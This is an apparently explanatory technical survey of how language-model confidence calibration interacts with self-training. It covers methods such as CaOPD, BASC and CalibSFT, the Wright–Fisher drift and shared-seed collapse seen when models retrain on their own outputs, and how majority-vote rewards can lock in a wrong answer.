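CaOPD keeps the teacher's guidance on reasoning but replaces its confidence. For each question, it samples several answers from the student without extra help, checks them, and calculates the success rate. It then overwrites the stated confidence in a student response with this rate. It makes the same change in the teacher's prompt, where a demonstration might end with a confidence of 1.0. Finally, it computes the usual distillation loss on the edited text. The confidence comes after the reasoning, so the edit barely affects the loss on the reasoning tokens.

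CaOPD gives every answer to a question the same target, whether the answer is right or wrong. These targets can therefore teach a model to separate easy questions from hard ones, but they don't teach it to tell a good answer from a bad one to the same question.

To keep the targets current, the program periodically copies the latest weights to a fast text generator, samples eight new answers per question, and uses the new success rates in the next updates. SDPO already generates several answers per question, so CaOPD only has to check them. SDFT normally generates one, so sampling the eight takes extra computation.

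The teacher changes more slowly. Its weights are a running average of the student's, updated after every step:

θ_teacher ← 0.95 θ_teacher + 0.05 θ_student.

This average reflects student weights that are about 19 steps old. It smooths the teacher's token probabilities, while the target success rate still comes from the student's recent answers.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a target from an old snapshot would soon misrepresent the student's ability, but they don't train a model on stale targets for comparison. Their experiments therefore show the effect of replacing the teacher's confidence with measured success rates, but not how much refreshing those rates helps.

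The accuracy gains reported for CaOPD suggest how stale a snapshot of the targets could become. With its SDPO version, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 31.0% to 80.3% on chemistry and from 64.7% to 70.9% on tool use. If accuracy rose by the same amount on the training questions, targets measured before training would end up about 49 points too low on chemistry but only 6 points too low on tool use.

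### CaOPD compared with other training methods

Zhang and colleagues measure discrimination by strict pairwise ranking, the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting as zero. A model that always states a confidence of 1.0 scores 0, but would score 0.5 on AUROC. The table gives their results for Qwen3-8B, where GRPO is ordinary reinforcement learning for correctness and RLCR adds the Brier penalty discussed earlier.

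| Method | Chemistry accuracy | ECE | Strict ranking | Tool-use accuracy | ECE | Strict ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31.0% | 0.587 | 0.307 | 64.7% | 0.324 | 0.396 |
| SDFT | 49.1% | 0.486 | 0.387 | 67.6% | 0.321 | 0.085 |
| CaOPD with SDFT | 50.0% | 0.266 | 0.599 | 70.6% | 0.228 | 0.555 |
| GRPO | 74.5% | 0.169 | 0.522 | 65.7% | 0.304 | 0.528 |
| SDPO | 80.6% | 0.157 | 0.571 | 66.2% | 0.298 | 0.504 |
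| RLCR | 65.8% | 0.143 | 0.546 | 61.9% | 0.175 | 0.556 |
| CaOPD with SDPO | 80.3% | 0.141 | 0.669 | 70.9% | 0.133 | 0.573 |

CaOPD and RLCR had almost the same ECE on chemistry, but CaOPD was 14.5 points more accurate. Some of that difference came from SDPO, which beat GRPO by 6 points without any calibration training. RLCR was 8.7 points less accurate than GRPO here, a much larger loss than in its developers' own experiments. For Olmo-3-7B on chemistry, RLCR had slightly lower ECE than CaOPD (0.229 against 0.241) but much lower accuracy (53.4% against 64.0%).

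If lagging targets were the main remaining problem, the models would be underconfident after training, because their accuracy rose. Qwen3-8B was underconfident on average in all four of its CaOPD runs, but Olmo-3-7B was overconfident in all four of its own, by 8 to 23 points, which lag can't explain. Average confidence can also be close to accuracy when calibration is poor. With SDFT-based CaOPD on tool use, Qwen3-8B's average confidence was within a point of its accuracy, yet its ECE was 0.228.

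Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of answers used to compute each target from 1 to 32. Accuracy hardly changed, but models trained with four or fewer answers per target remained overconfident. With eight, average confidence came close to accuracy and the ranking score peaked. Using more than eight added little. They argue that small samples fail because the targets are too coarse, since one answer can only give a target of 0 or 1, while eight can give nine different values.

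The loss may explain why the error was towards overconfidence. Coarseness alone doesn't, since success rates estimated from one answer and from eight have the same average. The loss matches probabilities over confidence tokens, so targets of 0 and 1 need not teach a model to write 0.5, and reverse KL tends to concentrate probability on one likely value rather than on a value in between. If the loss is the cause, the case for frequent small batches in the earlier table doesn't apply to CaOPD, because its loss doesn't average noisy targets.

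### Training on a second task

Calibration can also go out of date when developers train a model on a new task. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on tool use and then on chemistry. The model's ECE on chemistry was 0.513 with SDFT and 0.126 with CaOPD. The CaOPD figure was lower than when the model was trained with CaOPD on chemistry alone, and accuracy was slightly higher than with SDFT.

In the opposite order, SDFT had a strict ranking score of zero on tool use, with an average confidence of 99.9% and an accuracy of 64.7%. CaOPD raised the ranking score to 0.510 and cut ECE from 0.352 to 0.253. CaOPD helped Olmo-3-7B much less, with an ECE of 0.285 compared with 0.294 for SDFT. The CaOPD model had become underconfident, with an average confidence of 43% and an accuracy of 67.6%.

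When Qwen3-8B was trained on one task and tested on the other, the results depended on which task it was trained on. After training on tool use, its ECE on chemistry was 0.358 with CaOPD and 0.599 with SDFT. The lower confidence it learned from CaOPD training on chemistry did not carry over to tool use, where its average confidence was 0.95 and its accuracy 64.7%. Its ECE there was 0.307, barely better than SDFT's 0.329.

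### CaOPD without an answer checker

For tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically, Zhang and colleagues propose a variant in which the teacher, with its extra help, writes a reference answer. The target is then the share of the student's answers that match it. If the student gives the same wrong answer eight times and the teacher's answer is right, the target is 0, whereas the student's agreement rate would be 1.

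With the SDFT version on Qwen3-8B, the variant without a checker raised ECE only from 0.266 to 0.271 on chemistry and from 0.228 to 0.240 on tool use. Accuracy on tool use fell from 70.6% to 68.3%. The paper attributes the losses to mistakes by the teacher and to equivalent answers that the comparison failed to match. The variant still relies on an external anchor, because the SDFT teacher sees a correct demonstration from the dataset.

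### Targets computed once

Other methods compute the targets once, from the original model's samples, and never update them. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) do this without correctness labels in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration*. They sample several answers to each question, ask the model whether each is correct, and take the probability of "Yes" as that answer's initial confidence. An answer's target is the summed confidence of the samples that agree with it, divided by the summed confidence of all samples.

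The earlier arithmetic example had five answers of 15, four of 12 and one of 18. If the initial confidence is 0.9 for each 12 and 0.6 for every other answer, the confidences sum to 3.0 for 15, 3.6 for 12 and 0.6 for 18. The target for 12 is then 0.50, compared with 0.42 for 15, the more common answer.

Huang and colleagues train the probability of "Yes" towards these targets and also train the model to reproduce answers whose target is above a threshold, which changes its answers after the program has fixed the targets. On three test sets from the same sources as the training questions, accuracy changes ranged from −0.7 to +5.2 points across three models, so the success rate probably changed only modestly during training. Agreement rates could change more, because the training reinforces answers on which the model already tends to agree.

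A stale target can also be too high. Llama-3.2-3B answered less accurately after Hager and colleagues finetuned it with their uncertainty distillation method, so targets that were right for the original model would overstate the finetuned model's success rate.

If the answering model never changes, old samples stay as good as new ones, so a program can sample once or keep adding samples to reduce the error. BASC, the method in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, relies on this. It samples two answers to each question from a frozen model and records 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The expected value of this record is the first answer's chance of matching another sample. A separate predictor learns this chance from many questions, and a second fitting step on held-out questions adjusts its scores.

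CaOPD did poorly with one sample per target, but one comparison per question is enough for BASC because its fitting methods estimate averages. Across 36 combinations of model and dataset, BASC's ECE against correctness averaged 0.083, compared with 0.197 for token probabilities. Sampling 100 answers at test time gave a similar ECE of 0.090 but a much higher AUROC (0.836 against BASC's 0.685). BASC, fitted with 800 responses, was better calibrated than two simpler predictors fitted to more precise agreement rates from 8,000 responses.

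BASC also guarantees a bound on error, but it measures that error against the agreement rate, not correctness. With n held-out questions, the bound shrinks roughly as n^(−1/6), so halving it takes about 64 times as many questions. The error relative to correctness can be larger by up to the gap between the agreement rate and accuracy among answers with the same stated confidence.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration questions and answers come from the same distribution as those seen in use, so updating the answering model would break it. An outdated correction can be worse than none. In the BASC experiments, which changed the questions rather than the model, the researchers adjusted token probabilities on one mathematics dataset and tested them on another. Average ECE was 0.140, worse than the 0.101 of the unadjusted probabilities.

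Developers can also finish training a model's answers before they train its confidence. This removes most of the lag, but the confidence training may still change the answers a little because both depend on the same weights.

### Could a moving target improve generalization?

Damani and colleagues give three possible explanations for RLCR's better calibration on unfamiliar tasks. Constant readjustment may make confidence more robust, RLCR reasons about its uncertainty in writing, and one network can use the same internal representations to answer and to judge. After training on HotpotQA, RLCR had an average ECE of 0.21 and an AUROC of 0.68 in other domains, compared with 0.24 and 0.58 for the better-calibrated of the two language-model classifiers trained on a finished model's answers.

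An ablation supports the explanation based on written reasoning. When the RLCR model skipped its uncertainty analysis at test time, its ECE in other domains rose from 0.21 to 0.26, slightly above the classifier's 0.24. Skipping the analysis also departs from the format the model had learned, which could explain part of the increase. A linear probe on the finished model's activations had an ECE of 0.38, which suggests that shared representations alone are insufficient, although the probe may miss much of the relevant information.

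A recent comparison gives the moving-target hypothesis little support. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. One of their methods, ReDoubt, trains the answers first and then only the confidence. Its ECE on the other tasks was 0.240, against 0.312 for RLCR, and the two methods had nearly equal AUROC. A nearly fixed target therefore generalized at least as well as a moving one here, but ReDoubt also uses a different reward and an extra training stage.

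To test directly whether the target's movement itself helps, researchers could save responses from many stages of an RLCR run and train three copies of the same model to write an uncertainty analysis and a confidence for each response. The first copy would see the responses in their original order, the second would see them shuffled, and the third would see only responses from the final model, with everything else held constant. If the movement helps, the first copy should be better calibrated on new tasks than the second. If the first two do equally well and both beat the third, the benefit comes from varied examples. Each version would need several runs because the differences could be small.

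### Confidence values that a model rarely states

A refreshed target helps little if the model never states a confidence near it. Wang and colleagues use the term "confidence prior" for the distribution of confidence values that a model states before reinforcement learning. They sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, and fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5. The models also stated high confidence in wrong answers.

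Suppose a model chooses among a fixed set of confidence values and earns the negative Brier score. It states value i with probability πᵢ, the expected reward for that value is uᵢ, and the average reward is J. The gradient for the score that controls πᵢ is

πᵢ(uᵢ − J).

A rarely stated value gets a weak update even when it is the best one. If the true success rate is 0.4 and the model states 0.9 with probability 0.98 and 0.4 with probability 0.02, the gradient towards 0.4 is about 0.005. If the model stated the two values equally often, the gradient would be 0.063, about 13 times as large. When the probability of stating 0.4 is 0.02, there is only a 15% chance that any response in a group of eight states it. CaOPD avoids this exploration problem because the program writes the measured rate into the training text.

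Wang and colleagues found that confidence stayed concentrated on a few values during reinforcement learning. With RLCR and the methods of Li and colleagues and Ma and colleagues, eight responses to a question contained fewer than 5.3 different confidence values on average. ECE improved during training, but AUROC fell from between 0.71 and 0.74 to between 0.64 and 0.68. On the mathematics benchmarks, however, RLCR had a higher AUROC than the untrained model (0.82 against 0.72), so the decline during training doesn't mean the finished model ranked its answers worse. Its confidence still adjusted too little to difficulty. Accuracy was 39.1 points lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, while average confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

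The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, adds a supervised stage before reinforcement learning. It samples 50 responses per question from the original model and sets each response's target halfway between the question's success rate and that response's correctness (1 or 0). At a success rate of 0.4, correct responses get 0.7 and wrong ones 0.2. The average target is still 0.4, but the targets now train the model to distinguish right answers from wrong ones to the same question.

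Because 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0 or 1, Wang and colleagues select equal numbers of examples for each confidence value. They train the model on the confidence tokens in all of these responses, but on the reasoning and answers only in correct ones, so that it doesn't learn to imitate mistakes. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as usual. Starting from CalibSFT improved average ECE and AUROC for all five methods they tested, and average accuracy rose slightly. The table shows ECE.

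| Reinforcement-learning method | Mathematics, original start | Mathematics, CalibSFT start | Other reasoning, original start | Other reasoning, CalibSFT start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.086 | 0.312 | 0.182 |
| ReDoubt | 0.169 | 0.143 | 0.240 | 0.189 |
| CoCA (Li and colleagues) | 0.200 | 0.185 | 0.241 | 0.189 |
| DCPO (Ma and colleagues) | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.324 | 0.173 |
| C3RL | 0.281 | 0.144 | 0.480 | 0.174 |

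CalibSFT computes its targets once, so they are out of date by the end of reinforcement learning. This matters less than in purely offline training, because the targets only set the starting point and the later rewards depend on the model's current answers. On the easy mathematics set GSM8K, the model was right 94.6% of the time after CalibSFT alone, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.03 to 0.31, probably because the balanced examples made low confidence too common. After reinforcement learning with RLCR, its ECE returned to 0.03.

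## Where does a model settle when its own answers are the only data?

Developers sometimes fine-tune a model on its own answers, to improve it or to avoid paying for labels. If training uses no answer key or human-written text, all the training answers come from the model's own answer distribution, and training then changes that distribution to fit them. Any confidence derived from the distribution, such as the agreement rate, changes with it.

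### Why exact samples give no direction

Fine-tuning usually minimizes the cross-entropy loss. For a training answer y, this loss is −log π(y), where π(y) is the probability that the model gives to y. If the model itself draws y from π, the gradient of log π(y), averaged over all possible answers, is

E[∇ log π(y)] = Σ π(y) · ∇π(y)/π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇(1) = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1.

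In the earlier arithmetic example, the model answers 15 with probability 0.5, 12 with probability 0.4 and 18 with probability 0.1. Each sample of 12 raises its logit (the raw score the model converts into a probability) in proportion to 0.6. Each sample of 15 or 18 lowers the logit of 12 in proportion to 0.4. Since 12 makes up 40% of the samples, the average change is 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.

A complete refit changes nothing either, because the best fit to an unlimited number of answers is the distribution that produced them. Every answer distribution is therefore performatively stable. In the update a + bq, this is the case a = 0, b = 1, so the model keeps answering 12 with probability 0.4, whether or not 12 is correct.

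In *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, Riis (2026) describes all the fixed points for n-gram models, which predict each word from only the few words before it. Even with a vocabulary of two words and a context of two words, the fixed points form a four-dimensional set.

The performatively optimal models are those that always give the same answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. A model's average loss on its own answers is the entropy of its answer distribution, which is lowest, at zero, when the answer never varies. Retraining on exact samples does not systematically move a model towards them, because each update treats the sampled answers as fixed data.

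### What finite samples add

Real training uses a limited number of answers. Suppose each round draws K answers to a question and sets each answer's new probability to its frequency in that sample. Riis shows that this is the Wright–Fisher process, a standard model of random drift in population genetics. Each answer's expected probability stays the same from round to round, but diversity shrinks on average.

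Let D be the chance that two independent answers differ. Two answers from the refitted model copy the same one of the K samples with probability 1/K, and then they must agree. Otherwise they copy two separate samples, which differ with probability D. Therefore

expected new D = (1 − 1/K) D.

With K = 8, each round keeps seven eighths of the diversity on average, and about 26% remains after ten rounds. In the arithmetic example, D falls from 0.58 to about 0.15. With K = 100, about 90% of the diversity remains after ten rounds.

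Rare answers tend to disappear first. Eight samples have a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of containing no 18, but a less than 2% chance of containing no 12. Once an answer disappears, its probability is zero and it can't return, so the process ends when only one answer is left. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) applied the same model to image generators that learn from their own output, and noted that a finite population always reaches such an absorbing state.

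Since expected probabilities never change, each answer's chance of being the last one left equals its initial probability. The model therefore has a 40% chance of ending up always right and a 60% chance of ending up always wrong. Over many questions like this one, average accuracy stays at 40%, but the agreement rate rises to 100% on every question. A model trained to report its agreement rate would end up reporting 100% confidence on every question, even though 60% of its answers were wrong. Sampling noise can produce this outcome without any reward for agreement.

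### Small steps and shared weights

Fine-tuning normally moves a model only part of the way towards its sampled answers. If each round samples K answers and replaces a fraction s of the old distribution with theirs, Riis's formula gives an answer's new probability a variance of s²p(1 − p)/K, where p is its old probability. Each round therefore multiplies the expected diversity by 1 − s²/K. With s = 0.1 and K = 8, 98.8% remains after ten rounds, about the same as after one complete refit to all 80 answers. An answer missing from one round's samples keeps 90% of its probability instead of dropping to zero.

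Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, find the same dependence for gradient training. They prove that the parameters don't drift on average, but that expected entropy still falls if entropy is a concave function of the parameters along every possible update. The guaranteed drop per step is proportional to the squared step size divided by the number of samples. With two possible answers and one adjustable logit, for example, the concavity condition holds only while the more common answer has a probability below about 0.82.

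They also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on its own answers to school mathematics problems. The model's entropy fluctuated from step to step but declined over the run. Entropy also declined when they penalized every sampled answer instead of reinforcing it, which fits the explanation that noise causes the decline. They used only one random seed.

Shared weights also affect the rate, because fitting an answer to one question can change the answers to others. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) repeatedly retrained small networks on their own output. Networks that generate sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen, and lost diversity more slowly than the Wright–Fisher process predicts. An image generator concentrated on its most common outputs and lost diversity faster, going from thirty types of image to one within fifteen rounds. The factor 1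 − 1/K therefore can't predict how fast a particular language model will lose diversity.

### Samplers that change the distribution

The zero-gradient identity requires samples that follow the model's probabilities exactly, but many samplers favour likely answers. Goyal and Yadav (2026), in *When Should Self-Training Be Reversed?*, analyse samplers that draw each answer with probability proportional to π(y)^α, with α > 1. For a one-token answer, this is sampling at temperature 1/α, which multiplies the logits by α before they are converted into probabilities. They prove that with such a sampler, the average update lowers the Rényi entropy, a variant of Shannon entropy.

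With α = 2, one complete refit changes the probabilities of the answers 15, 12 and 18 from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to about 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. A second refit gives 0.71, 0.29 and 0.001. This sharpening always favours the most common answer and continues even with unlimited samples, whereas random drift can leave any answer as the last one.

Some developers try to correct the bias by training a model briefly on its own samples and then moving its parameters in the opposite direction. Goyal and Yadav show that this raises entropy but improves the model only if its distribution was too narrow. For example, suppose the model and the true distribution are both bell curves centred on 0, and the true distribution has a standard deviation of 1. Reversing the update helps if the model's standard deviation is below 1 and hurts if it is above 1.

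Some language models write several tokens at once, choosing each independently of the others, so their samples don't follow their own joint distribution. Han (2026), in *Sampler Drift and Learning Error in Self-Distilled Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained two such models on their own answers for four rounds. The average position of the first end-of-answer token moved from 199 to 47 in one model and from 170 to 53 in the other. In the first round, learning error moved this position about as far as the sampler did, so a better sampler would have removed only part of the change.

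### Five rounds of self-training on Qwen3-1.7B

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, measured how self-training affects a model's confidence. In each of five rounds, Qwen3-1.7B answered the same 3,000 factual questions once, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those answers for two passes. They tested it on 600 other questions, all multiple choice, and read its confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters rather than asking it to state a number.

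The original model was right 57.3% of the time, with an average confidence of 96.3%. Anything that softened its probabilities would therefore have improved its ECE, even if it made confidence no more informative. To avoid this, Sumit and colleagues first calibrated the model by dividing its logits by a temperature of about 10.5, which gave an ECE of 0.074 on held-out questions. They kept that temperature for the later rounds and measured how far average confidence moved from accuracy.

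After five rounds of the standard loop, accuracy had fallen from 0.573 to 0.567 and AUROC from 0.711 to 0.704, both within the noise. Average confidence was now 0.049 above accuracy. But the ranking got worse among the most confident fifth of answers, where accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

Sumit and colleagues found that the sharpening occurred because the loop fitted each answer twice and used top-p truncation. This method samples only from the most likely tokens, here the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. The table shows how much of the entropy of the model's answers remained, on average, after each round.

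| Sampling | Two passes over each answer | One pass |
|---|---|---|
| Top-p truncation | 0.795 | 0.944 |
| Exact | 0.856 | 1.003 |

In the standard loop, entropy fell by 60% over four rounds. Truncation has more effect as the model sharpens, because the sampler always picks a token once its probability reaches 0.95. A token reached that threshold at 73% of steps in the original model and at 90% after five rounds.

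Fitting an answer twice pulls the model further towards that answer without adding information about the rest of the distribution. In the simple drift model, a second pass over the same answers roughly doubles s, which quadruples the loss of diversity, while a second round with fresh answers would only double it. The benefit of a single pass doesn't come only from training less. A control run with the same number of steps made two passes over half the answers and kept 0.881 of its entropy per round, compared with 0.944 for a single pass over all of them.

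With one pass and exact sampling, entropy was 0.292 in the first round and 0.296 four rounds later, as the zero-gradient identity predicts. Each question had only one sampled answer, so a complete refit would have removed all diversity at once. Small steps and shared weights can therefore make sampling drift very slow, though this result comes from a single run. The model's confidence on the multiple-choice questions ended 0.073 below its accuracy, so steady entropy on the training answers did not keep it calibrated elsewhere.

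### What the remedies do to confidence

Sumit and colleagues also tested several methods that other researchers had proposed to counter collapse or overconfidence. Truncated cross-entropy ignores tokens that the model already predicts with a probability above 0.9. Focal loss keeps those tokens but gives them less weight. An entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading its probabilities more widely. Sumit and colleagues also replaced half of the model's answers with reference answers from the datasets.

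The table gives averages over three runs after five rounds. The confidence gap is average confidence minus accuracy at the original temperature. Accuracy was between 0.563 and 0.569 in every row.

| Method | AUROC | Confidence gap | ECE, original temperature | ECE, updated temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loop | 0.704 | +0.049 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Two passes over half the answers | 0.721 | −0.003 | 0.083 | 0.082 |
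| One pass | 0.727 | −0.017 | 0.091 | 0.080 |
| Truncated cross-entropy | 0.714 | −0.019 | 0.092 | 0.088 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.715 | 0.000 | 0.080 | 0.083 |
| Focal loss | 0.742 | −0.132 | 0.147 | 0.094 |
| Two exact samples per question | 0.742 | −0.069 | 0.112 | 0.089 |
| Half reference answers | 0.720 | −0.190 | 0.192 | 0.074 |

A single pass, truncated cross-entropy, and the entropy bonus kept average confidence close to accuracy, but none clearly improved the ranking. Focal loss and two samples per question improved it but made the model underconfident. Focal loss may have helped only by weakening the training, since its AUROC was not reliably higher than that of the run on half the answers. In a single run, training only on the more confident half of each round's answers left confidence 0.046 above accuracy, while training on a random half left almost no gap.

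The updated temperature in the last column requires no new labels. After each round, Sumit and colleagues chose the temperature that gave the model the same average entropy on the test questions as the calibrated original had. For every method except one, which they ran only once, the resulting ECE was within 0.010 of the ECE from refitting the temperature with labels. The adjustment also kept the better ranking from focal loss, with an AUROC of 0.750 compared with 0.699 for the standard loop.

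This adjustment suits pure self-training because accuracy hardly changes. If training improved the answers, matching the old entropy would tend to leave confidence too low.

Sumit and colleagues compared the remedies on one small model and one multiple-choice test, and did not correct for multiple comparisons. They repeated the temperature measurements on an 8-billion-parameter model, where the label-free adjustment also worked, but did not repeat the full set of remedies.

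### Replayed random numbers

In some published experiments, language models started repeating phrases within a few rounds of self-training, much sooner than expected from sampling drift. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) found that the random numbers used for sampling can cause such a collapse.

They generated text with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. To choose a token, vLLM gives each candidate a random draw, determined by a number called the seed, and picks the candidate with the highest ratio of probability to draw. If a batch of requests shares one seed, a token with a low draw at a given position can be chosen in many unrelated texts. Fine-tuning then makes that token more likely, and if the next round uses the same seed, the token gets the same low draw again.

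In each round, Liu and Han kept 2,100 generated texts and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on them. They measured diversity as the share of four-word sequences that were unique. This share was at least 0.98 at the start, and the table shows it after three rounds.

| Seeds | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|
| One shared seed, the same every round | 0.152 | 0.051 |
| One shared seed, new every round | 0.955 | 0.981 |
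| A separate seed per request, the same every round | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| A separate seed per request, new every round | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The fast collapse required a seed that was both shared and repeated. The same contrast between a repeated shared seed and independent seeds appeared in seven models from five families, but not at a lower sampling temperature of 0.7, which was tested on two models. The damage also persisted in the weights. After three rounds, one phrase appeared in every text from StableLM-2-1.6B, and it still appeared in 46% of texts when the trained model was given a separate seed for each request.

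The Wright–Fisher formula assumes independent samples. In Liu and Han's simplified model, sharing a seed gives a rare token's probability about a thousand times the noise variance it would have with 2,100 independent texts. Repeating the seed also makes the noise point in the same direction every round, so it acts as a bias.

Even with independent seeds, self-training caused five of the eight models tested to drift slowly and three to become incoherent within three rounds, although their word sequences remained diverse. Most of these results come from one run per setting, on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

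Liu and Han found the same seeding pattern in a published study of model collapse. In the study's released data for one round, three quarters of the texts occurred 54 to 60 times each. Liu and Han did not test how much this affected the study's conclusions.

Reusing a seed can also make a calibration target wrong. If a program sends vLLM the same question in eight separate requests with the same seed, all eight answers can be identical. The measured agreement rate is then 1, and the measured success rate is either 0 or 1, regardless of the model's true answer distribution.

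### How much outside data does the loop need?

Data from outside the model can determine where the loop settles. Hardt considers a language model that trains each round on a mixture. A share λ of the text comes from the current model Pₜ, and the rest comes from a fixed source P*, such as human writing. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the new model equals the mixture, so

Pₜ₊₁ − P* = λ(Pₜ − P*).

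This is the update a + bq with b = λ, applied to every next-token probability. With a synthetic share of λ = 0.9, each round removes a tenth of the remaining error, and about 10% of the initial error is left after 22 rounds.

Hardt proves that the model converges to P* even if the share of real data shrinks over time, provided the shares from all rounds add up to infinity. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error after T rounds is 1/(T + 1) of its initial size, so it slowly approaches zero. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the sum is finite and the error never falls below half its initial size.

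Correction is much slower if developers keep all the old data, because the early model's mistakes stay in the training set. If each round adds r units of real text and g units of generated text, the error after t rounds shrinks in proportion to t^(−r/(r+g)). If r and g are equal and the initial pool is as large as one round's addition, reducing the error to 10% of its starting value takes about 127 rounds, compared with four if each round uses only new data. With 10% real data, it takes more than ten billion rounds instead of 22.

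However, keeping old data protects diversity. Suppose a model starts with a pool of eight answers to a question and adds eight of its own each round. The new answers make up 1/2 of the pool, then 1/3, then 1/4, so their random errors matter less each round. If we apply the factor 1 − s²/K to every round, about 92% of the pool's initial diversity remains on average, however long the process runs. If new answers completely replaced the old ones, the expected diversity would fall to zero.

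Hardt's results describe the population model, which learns from unlimited data. With finite samples, Gilestro shows that a loop with some real data settles below the diversity of the real source. If each round adds m real samples to a much larger number of generated ones, the model keeps about 2m/(2m + 1) of that diversity. It keeps two thirds with one real sample per round and 95% with ten, regardless of their share of the training set. Keeping rare items takes far more real samples, because an item that makes up one in ten thousand of the real data has only a 63% chance of appearing in a batch of ten thousand real samples.

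### Convergence and underconfidence

In Sumit and colleagues' run with reference answers, half of the training answers came from outside the model. Under Hardt's formula, a synthetic share of 0.5 should leave only about 3% of the initial error after five rounds. Yet the model's average confidence ended 0.190 below its accuracy, the largest gap in the table of remedies.

These results are compatible because they concern different quantities. Hardt's theorem describes next-token probabilities on the training distribution and assumes a perfect fit. Sumit and colleagues measured confidence on other questions, using a temperature of 10.5 fitted to the original, very overconfident model. Training on reference answers softened the model's probabilities, so dividing its logits by 10.5 reduced its confidence too much. Without temperature correction, the same training improved ECE by 0.072.

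Updating the temperature reduced ECE from 0.192 to 0.074, the lowest value in the table. In a single run of the 8-billion-parameter model with the same mixture, it reduced ECE from 0.225 to 0.075.

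## What happens when a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself?

Developers use a majority-vote reward when they have questions but no answer key. The model answers each question several times, and training reinforces the most common answer, whereas fine-tuning on exact samples of the model's own answers doesn't push it towards any particular answer. The average reward is the model's agreement rate, so majority-vote training directly raises a number that other methods use as a calibration target.

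### How the reward works

For each question, the training program samples K answers from the model, finds the most common one, and gives a reward of 1 to every answer that matches it and 0 to the rest. It then updates the model with GRPO or a similar algorithm. The best-known version, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), trains on the test questions.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model gives one of them with probability p, and K is 3. If all three samples agree, they earn the same reward and GRPO makes no update. If they split two to one, GRPO subtracts the average reward of 2/3 and divides by the standard deviation of 0.47. The update then raises the log-odds of the majority answer by an amount that doesn't depend on p. When p is 0.6, the answer wins two to one in 43% of groups and loses one to two in 29%, so on average it gains. In general, the average change in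 its log-odds is proportional to

p(1 − p)(2p − 1),

which is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below.

*Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) proves the same pattern for any odd K of at least 3. The proof pairs each group that contains the answer c times, where c is more than half of K, with the mirror-image group that contains it K − c times. The two groups change the log-odds by equal amounts in opposite directions, and the first is (p/(1 − p))^(2c−K) times as likely as the second. For every pair, this ratio is above 1 when p is above one half and below 1 when p is below one half. Training therefore moves p from one half towards 0 or 1, regardless of which answer is correct.

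The same instability appears if each round refits the model completely to the majority answers from many groups of three. The answer's new share is then 3p² − 2p³, which has a slope of 1.5 at p = 0.5. The same feedback strength drove confidence to 0 or 1 in the earlier retraining example.

### A question whose most common answer is wrong

The analysis in *Co-RL* treats all wrong answers as one, so it predicts failure whenever the correct answer has a share below one half. This is too pessimistic when the wrong answers differ. For example, a correct answer with a share of 0.4 will usually win against three wrong answers with shares of 0.2 each. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) analyses a closely related reward, in which each answer's reward is proportional to its current share. It proves that training almost always settles on the answer that was most common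 at the start, unless some other term spreads the answers out strongly enough.

Suppose a question has three answers with shares of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, and the second is correct. The table shows the result of repeatedly refitting the model to majority votes from many groups of three, with ties broken at random.

| Round | Most common answer (wrong) | Correct answer | Third answer (wrong) | Agreement rate minus accuracy |
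|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

A model trained to match its agreement rate would end up stating a confidence of 1 with an accuracy of 0. Its Brier score would be 0, the best possible, when measured against agreement, but 1, the worst possible, when measured against correctness. This state is stable because every new sample repeats the same wrong answer, so the agreement rate stays at 1 and keeps matching the stated confidence.

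Labelled data could expose the error, but a correction fitted before training would soon be out of date. At the start, the agreement rate on such questions is 0.45 and the accuracy is 0.35. By round 4, the agreement rate has risen to 0.69 and the accuracy has fallen to 0.25.

### The early race between close answers

Gradient training uses a limited number of samples, so chance can let the runner-up overtake the leader. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) derive the probability of this for small steps. If the answers don't affect one another except through the vote, the runner-up wins with probability

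1 − Φ(g / (σ√η)),

where g is the initial gap between the two leaders in log-probability, η is the step size, σ measures the noise in the votes, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For two answers and groups of three, with rewards centred but not divided by their standard deviation, σ works out at 2/3.

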